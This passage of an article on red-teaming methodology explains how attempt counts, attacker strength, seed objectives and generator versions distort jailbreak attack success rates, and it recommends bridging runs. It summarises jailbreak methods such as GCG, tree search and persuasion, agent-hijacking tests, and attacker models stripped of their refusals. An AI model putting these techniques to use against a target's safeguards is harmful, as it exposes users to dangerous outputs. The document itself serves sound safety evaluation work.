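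Their main example of incoherence comes from a study of Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta. The study reported an ASR of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an earlier one, GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective. GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and improves the string step by step. The researchers ran it for 500 steps and scored one response to the final version. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The researchers used it to collect eight responses under each of 49 settings, then scored the most promising of the 392.

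Even a request with a 1% chance of success per response has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. They suggest that scoring GCG on the best of 392 versions from its 500 steps would have been fairer.

They also repeated the experiment to see whether the sampling settings themselves made attacks more effective. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% under almost all settings. With the best of 49 responses, it rose as the settings became more random. This could happen if, for example, 20 of 100 requests always succeeded under one setting and the other 80 never did, while under another setting every request succeeded one time in five. Both settings would have a single-attempt ASR of 20%, but the best-of-49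 ASR would be 20% for the first and almost 100% for the second.

Repeating a request can therefore work about as well as a sophisticated attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between those figures means little. Before a team concludes that a new generator writes better attacks, it should check that those attacks outperform the same number of plain repeats.

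The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on Vicuna, another old open model, using 50 harmful requests. Rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per request from five separate searches, while DeepInception got one response. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The researchers then allowed each method five responses, which also meant cutting rewriting to a single search, and rewriting fell 50 percentage points behind DeepInception. They can't say how much of the reversal came from the number of responses and how much from the number of searches.

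CAISI tested attacks on agents using five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. Both figures are correct, and the higher one may be more realistic if an attacker can easily retry. But it would be a mistake to report 57% one year and 80% the next as a decline in safety when only the number of attempts had changed.

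A team that stores every attempt in order can often correct such a mismatch. If the old generator made ten attempts per objective and the new one makes 25, the team can count only the new generator's first ten. This works well when the attempts are independent. It is less reliable for a search whose strategy depends on its total budget, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of responses before the test. They add that equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal effort, since one method may use far more computing power to write each attack.

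### What can change without notice

Parts of an attack generator can change while its name stays the same, so the run record needs to describe the generator as thoroughly as it describes the target system.

| What changes | How it can move the ASR |
|---|---|
| Attacker model | A more capable model usually writes more effective attacks |
| The attacker's own refusals | An attacker model that declines to write an attack leaves the target untested, and the attempt may count as a failure |
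| Seed objectives | Milder requests succeed more often, even without a jailbreak |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give each objective more chances |
| Stopping rule | A search that stops at the first apparent success may end on a false alarm and never find a real one |
| Feedback to the attacker | An attacker that sees full replies or scores can improve its next attempt |
| Tool version | An update can add, repair or remove attacks, or change the default settings |

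Seed objectives are easy to overlook because they look interchangeable. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' study, all meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Models often answered such requests without any jailbreak. If a team replaced them with plainly harmful requests, its attack success rate would probably fall even if the model had not been fixed.

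Even a well-justified tool update can make new results impossible to compare with earlier ones. Before its agent test, the US AI Safety Institute spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding harmful tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address. It released the modified version as a separate program, described in NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, so testers can state which version they used.

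Some generators change by design because they keep training between rounds. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks averaged 221 characters before training and between 311 and 418 by the 24th iteration, and their opening words grew more alike. A team that ran such a generator in March and again in September would be using two different attackers unless it reloaded saved weights from March.

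*ACEA* (2026), which pits attacking and defending systems against each other, warns that the attacker in its results table was in a different state for one target than for the other three. Any difference between that target's column and the others could therefore come from the attacker as well as the target. Three runs of one unchanged pairing also gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%, which is a reason to run a generator several times before attributing a difference to a new version.

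### How much a stronger attacker matters

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) measured the effect of the attacker model across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The study used four attack methods, 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts per request. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first fine-tuned the 22 attacker models to remove their refusals. They estimated each model's general ability from its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

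Averaged over all targets, success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's exam score. Against any one target, it depended on the gap between the two models' scores and dropped sharply once the target was the more capable of the two. The researchers described this with logits, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Their median curve is:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

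Suppose the target scores 60% on the exam, and a team replaces an attacker that scores 50% with one that scores 60%. The curve predicts that the ASR will rise from about 18% to 31% even though the target is the same, and a rise that large could hide a useful fix.

The curve is only a rough guide. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than it predicts, and the fit varied between model families. It is also based on exam performance as a measure of attacking skill, but special training can improve that skill separately. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the best trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goals used in training, compared with 34% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. On other goals, the rates were 29% and 21%. Retraining a generator can therefore raise its success rate much more in some categories than in others.

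Panfilov and colleagues also varied the model that scores responses during the search. A better scorer raised the single-attempt ASR a lot because it helped the program choose its best attack, but it made almost no difference to the ASR across all 25 attempts.

They conclude that the release of a much stronger open model is a reason to re-test systems already in use. If the bank re-tests its assistant with the new model as the attacker, a higher ASR will mean that the danger has grown, though the assistant itself may be no worse than before.

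### Three Claude models and two attackers

A study of three Anthropic models shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations afterwards. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). All three were tested on 7,826 harmful requests with two attack methods. In the tree search (TAP), an attacker model writes several versions of a request, a scorer rates the target's replies, and the program develops the most promising versions further. In the persuasion method (PAP), the attacker rewrites the request once, for example by claiming authority, and gets no feedback.

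In the first round, Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using a version of Qwen3-32B without its refusal training. When Fable 5.1 came some months later, that attacker was no longer the strongest available, so Franco switched to a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The scorer that guides the tree search also changed, from Qwen3.7 Max to the attacker model itself. The panel of five judge models from five companies stayed the same, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the response harmful.

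| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
| ASR, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew a response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among answered attempts, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

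Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so their rates can be compared directly. Fable 5.1 faced a new attacker, so the rise from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for Fable 5.1 could come from the change in target, the change in attacker or both. Franco acknowledges this and gives three reasons to think the new attacker doesn't explain the whole rise.

One argument is that a stronger attacker should help all methods about equally, whereas the gap among answered attempts was 16-fold under persuasion and "exactly zero" under tree search. The published figures don't support either number. Under persuasion, the success counts differ by a factor of 18, or 14 among answered attempts. Under tree search, the rates are 9.74% and 12.07%, which imply roughly 4,000 and 5,700 answered attempts. If the attempts were independent, that gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

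The assumption behind this argument is also doubtful. Panfilov and colleagues found that success rose more steeply with attacker ability for some methods than for others, so a stronger attacker may not help every method equally. The new scorer may also have hidden some of the gap under tree search. The judge panel saw only responses that the scorer had flagged, and it confirmed 94% of the flags for Fable 5.1, compared with 60% for Fable 5. This could mean that the new scorer flagged responses more cautiously and missed more real successes.

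Franco also argues that a stronger attacker could not make a target safer, yet attack success on child-safety requests "more than halved" under tree search. In the table, the rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, a drop of slightly less than half. This does suggest that Fable 5.1 improved on these requests under tree search. But under persuasion, successes in the same category rose from 1 to 34, and the rate across both methods barely changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%. Even if the improvement in one category is real, the new attacker may have raised the rates in others.

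The remaining argument is that the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. Size is weak evidence, because the most successful attacker in the faithfulness study was a small model. The reason Franco gave for switching also implies that the newer model is the stronger attacker.

The size of the gap under persuasion is better evidence. On Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, a rise from 0.42% to 7.63% would require the attacker to improve as much as a model going from 50% to about 85% on the exam. That would be a very large step between two models of similar size. However, the researchers fitted the curve to the best of several methods and many attempts, so it may not apply to a single persuasive message. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but by an unknown amount. Franco similarly defends the direction of the difference but not its size.

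Fable 5 had the lowest ASR however many judges had to agree, from 4.45% when one was enough to 0.82% when all five were required. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough, but Fable 5.1 had the higher rate when three or more had to agree. With all five, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.11% and Opus 4.8's was 1.37%. Franco takes the growing gap between the two Fable models under stricter rules as a sign that the harmful responses were real. But a better attacker would also draw out more clearly harmful responses, so this check helps rule out judging errors as the cause of the gap, but not the change of attacker.

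Response rates also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave no response to nearly half the attempts, and an empty response can't count as harmful. Under tree search, most of its advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears when only answered attempts are counted. Franco concludes that Fable 5 is not much harder to break once it responds, but an attacker who gets no answer has still failed. The rates for answered attempts also cover different prompts for each model, and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous ones unanswered.

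Franco also tried six kinds of fixed disguise, such as encodings and role-play templates, on the two older models. In 46,956 attempts per model, these succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04%). If a team had tested Opus 4.8 with fixed disguises one month and tree search the next, the measured attack success rate would have risen 50-fold even though the model hadn't changed.

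Franco says that testing Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much the attacker contributed, but has not run that test. For the tree search, the test would also need the newer scorer.

### When the whole benchmark changes

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measures a "resilience gap", the increase in unsafe responses when testers add a jailbreak to a plain harmful request. The average gap fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against taking this drop as direct evidence that models have become safer, because the tested systems, seed prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed between the versions.

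The choice of systems alone could account for much of the drop. Version 1.0 covered three smaller systems, with an average gap of about 21 points, and five larger ones. Since the overall average was 7.57, the larger systems must have averaged about −0.5, so jailbreaks made them slightly less likely to respond unsafely. With equal numbers of smaller and larger systems, the overall average would have been about 10 points. The smaller systems' average is close to the result from version 0.5, though three systems are too few to show that nothing improved.

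It is impossible to calculate afterward how much each of the four changes contributed to the drop. To find out, MLCommons would have needed to run some of the same systems through both versions.

### Bridging runs

A bridging run supplies this missing comparison by testing the old target system with the new generator. In an invented example, the bank's old assistant had an ASR of 20% with the old generator. After the bank fixed the assistant and upgraded the generator, the ASR was 18%. The fix may have helped more than this small drop suggests, because the generator changed too. The bank therefore runs the two missing combinations, the old assistant with the new generator and the fixed assistant with the old generator.

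| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 20% | 36% |
| New assistant | 6% | 18% |

Reading down each column shows the effect of the fix. It cut the ASR from 20% to 6% under the old generator and from 36% to 18% under the new one, so it at least halved the success rate in both cases. Reading across shows that the new generator is much stronger. The headline comparison, 20% against 18%, runs diagonally and mixes the two effects:

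18 − 20 = (36 − 20) + (18 − 36) = 16 − 18 = −2

If each rate comes from 400 independent attempts, the 95% interval for the headline change runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, so the headline change alone would be consistent with a fix that had no effect. Under the new generator, the interval for the fix's effect is a fall of about 12 to 24 points.

The bank can't use the bridging run to convert results from one series to the other, because the generator change affected the two assistants differently. The new generator multiplied the old assistant's ASR by 1.8 but tripled the new assistant's, from 6% to 18%. Multiplying by 1.8 would have predicted only 10.8% for the new assistant. The fix worked better against the old generator's attacks than against the new one's, perhaps because its developers had studied the old attacks. The bank should report both columns and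 compare results only within a column.

All four runs need the same objectives, number of attempts, stopping rule and judge, and the bank should do them close together.

A generator that adapts to its target should attack each assistant from scratch. If the bank instead let the new generator develop its attacks on the new assistant and then replayed them on the old one, only the new assistant would face attacks made for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes how unevenly attacks can transfer between models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. The 6% in the table should likewise come from running the old generator again, since a replay of its saved attacks might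 give a lower rate simply because they were made for the old assistant.

If four full runs are impractical, a team can run the two bridging combinations on a random sample of the bank's objectives. It should then calculate all four rates on that sample, so that a difference between objectives isn't mistaken for a difference between generators.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend much the same for benchmarks of what agents can do. When a benchmark changes, its maintainers should run some of the same candidates under both versions or treat the versions as separate. The paper argues for this without testing it experimentally, and little research has directly studied bridging runs for safety tests. The case for them rests mainly on the general principle of changing one thing at a time.

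### When the old system is gone

Providers withdraw models, so the old assistant may no longer be available when the new generator arrives. In the example, the bank would then be missing the 36% figure. It could still say that the ASR under the old generator fell from 20% to 6%, provided that the other test conditions matched. It could also say that the new generator succeeds 18% of the time against the current assistant. It couldn't say whether the fix helps against the new generator, because the old assistant's rate might have been 36%, or 18% as it is now.

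If the fix is a filter or a system prompt, the bank can still run the new generator against the current assistant with and without the fix.

The bank can also prepare for the next change by keeping a reference system, such as an open-weight model on its own server with fixed settings. It runs every new version of the generator against this system before using it elsewhere. If the attack success rate rises from 30% to 50%, the generator has become stronger, at least against that system. The bank can't use the ratio to adjust its other results, since a generator's advantage varies between targets. But if the success rate against the assistant rises by a similar amount, the bank will know not to assume that the assistant has become weaker.

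The old generator can disappear too, especially if it depends on a hosted attacker model, and then the bank can only replay the attacks it saved. The bank should therefore schedule bridging runs before either the old system or the old generator is retired, even if the new generator isn't yet its main one.

### When to start a new series

A small tool update needn't end a series of results. If the new version produces exactly the same attacks from the same objectives and handles the responses in the same way, testers can keep using the bank and note the version. If the attacks differ, they need to do a bridging run.

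A bridging run can't help if the bank moves from single attempts to the best of 25, or from privacy attacks to fraud, because the old and new rates measure different things. The bank then has to recalculate one of the rates from stored attempts or start a new series. It should also start a new series if it can run neither the old system nor the old generator.

An old generator may also almost never succeed against either the old or the new assistant, as happened with the fixed disguises on the two Claude models. Its results then can't show which assistant is safer, and the bank needs a stronger generator to measure progress.

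Maple and colleagues treat version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark as a new baseline of this kind for comparing later versions. The bank can do the same on a chart by ending the old line and starting a new one, each labelled with the generator's version. If the bank has a bridging run, both lines should include a point for the same assistant, so readers can see that the jump from 20% to 36% came from the generator.
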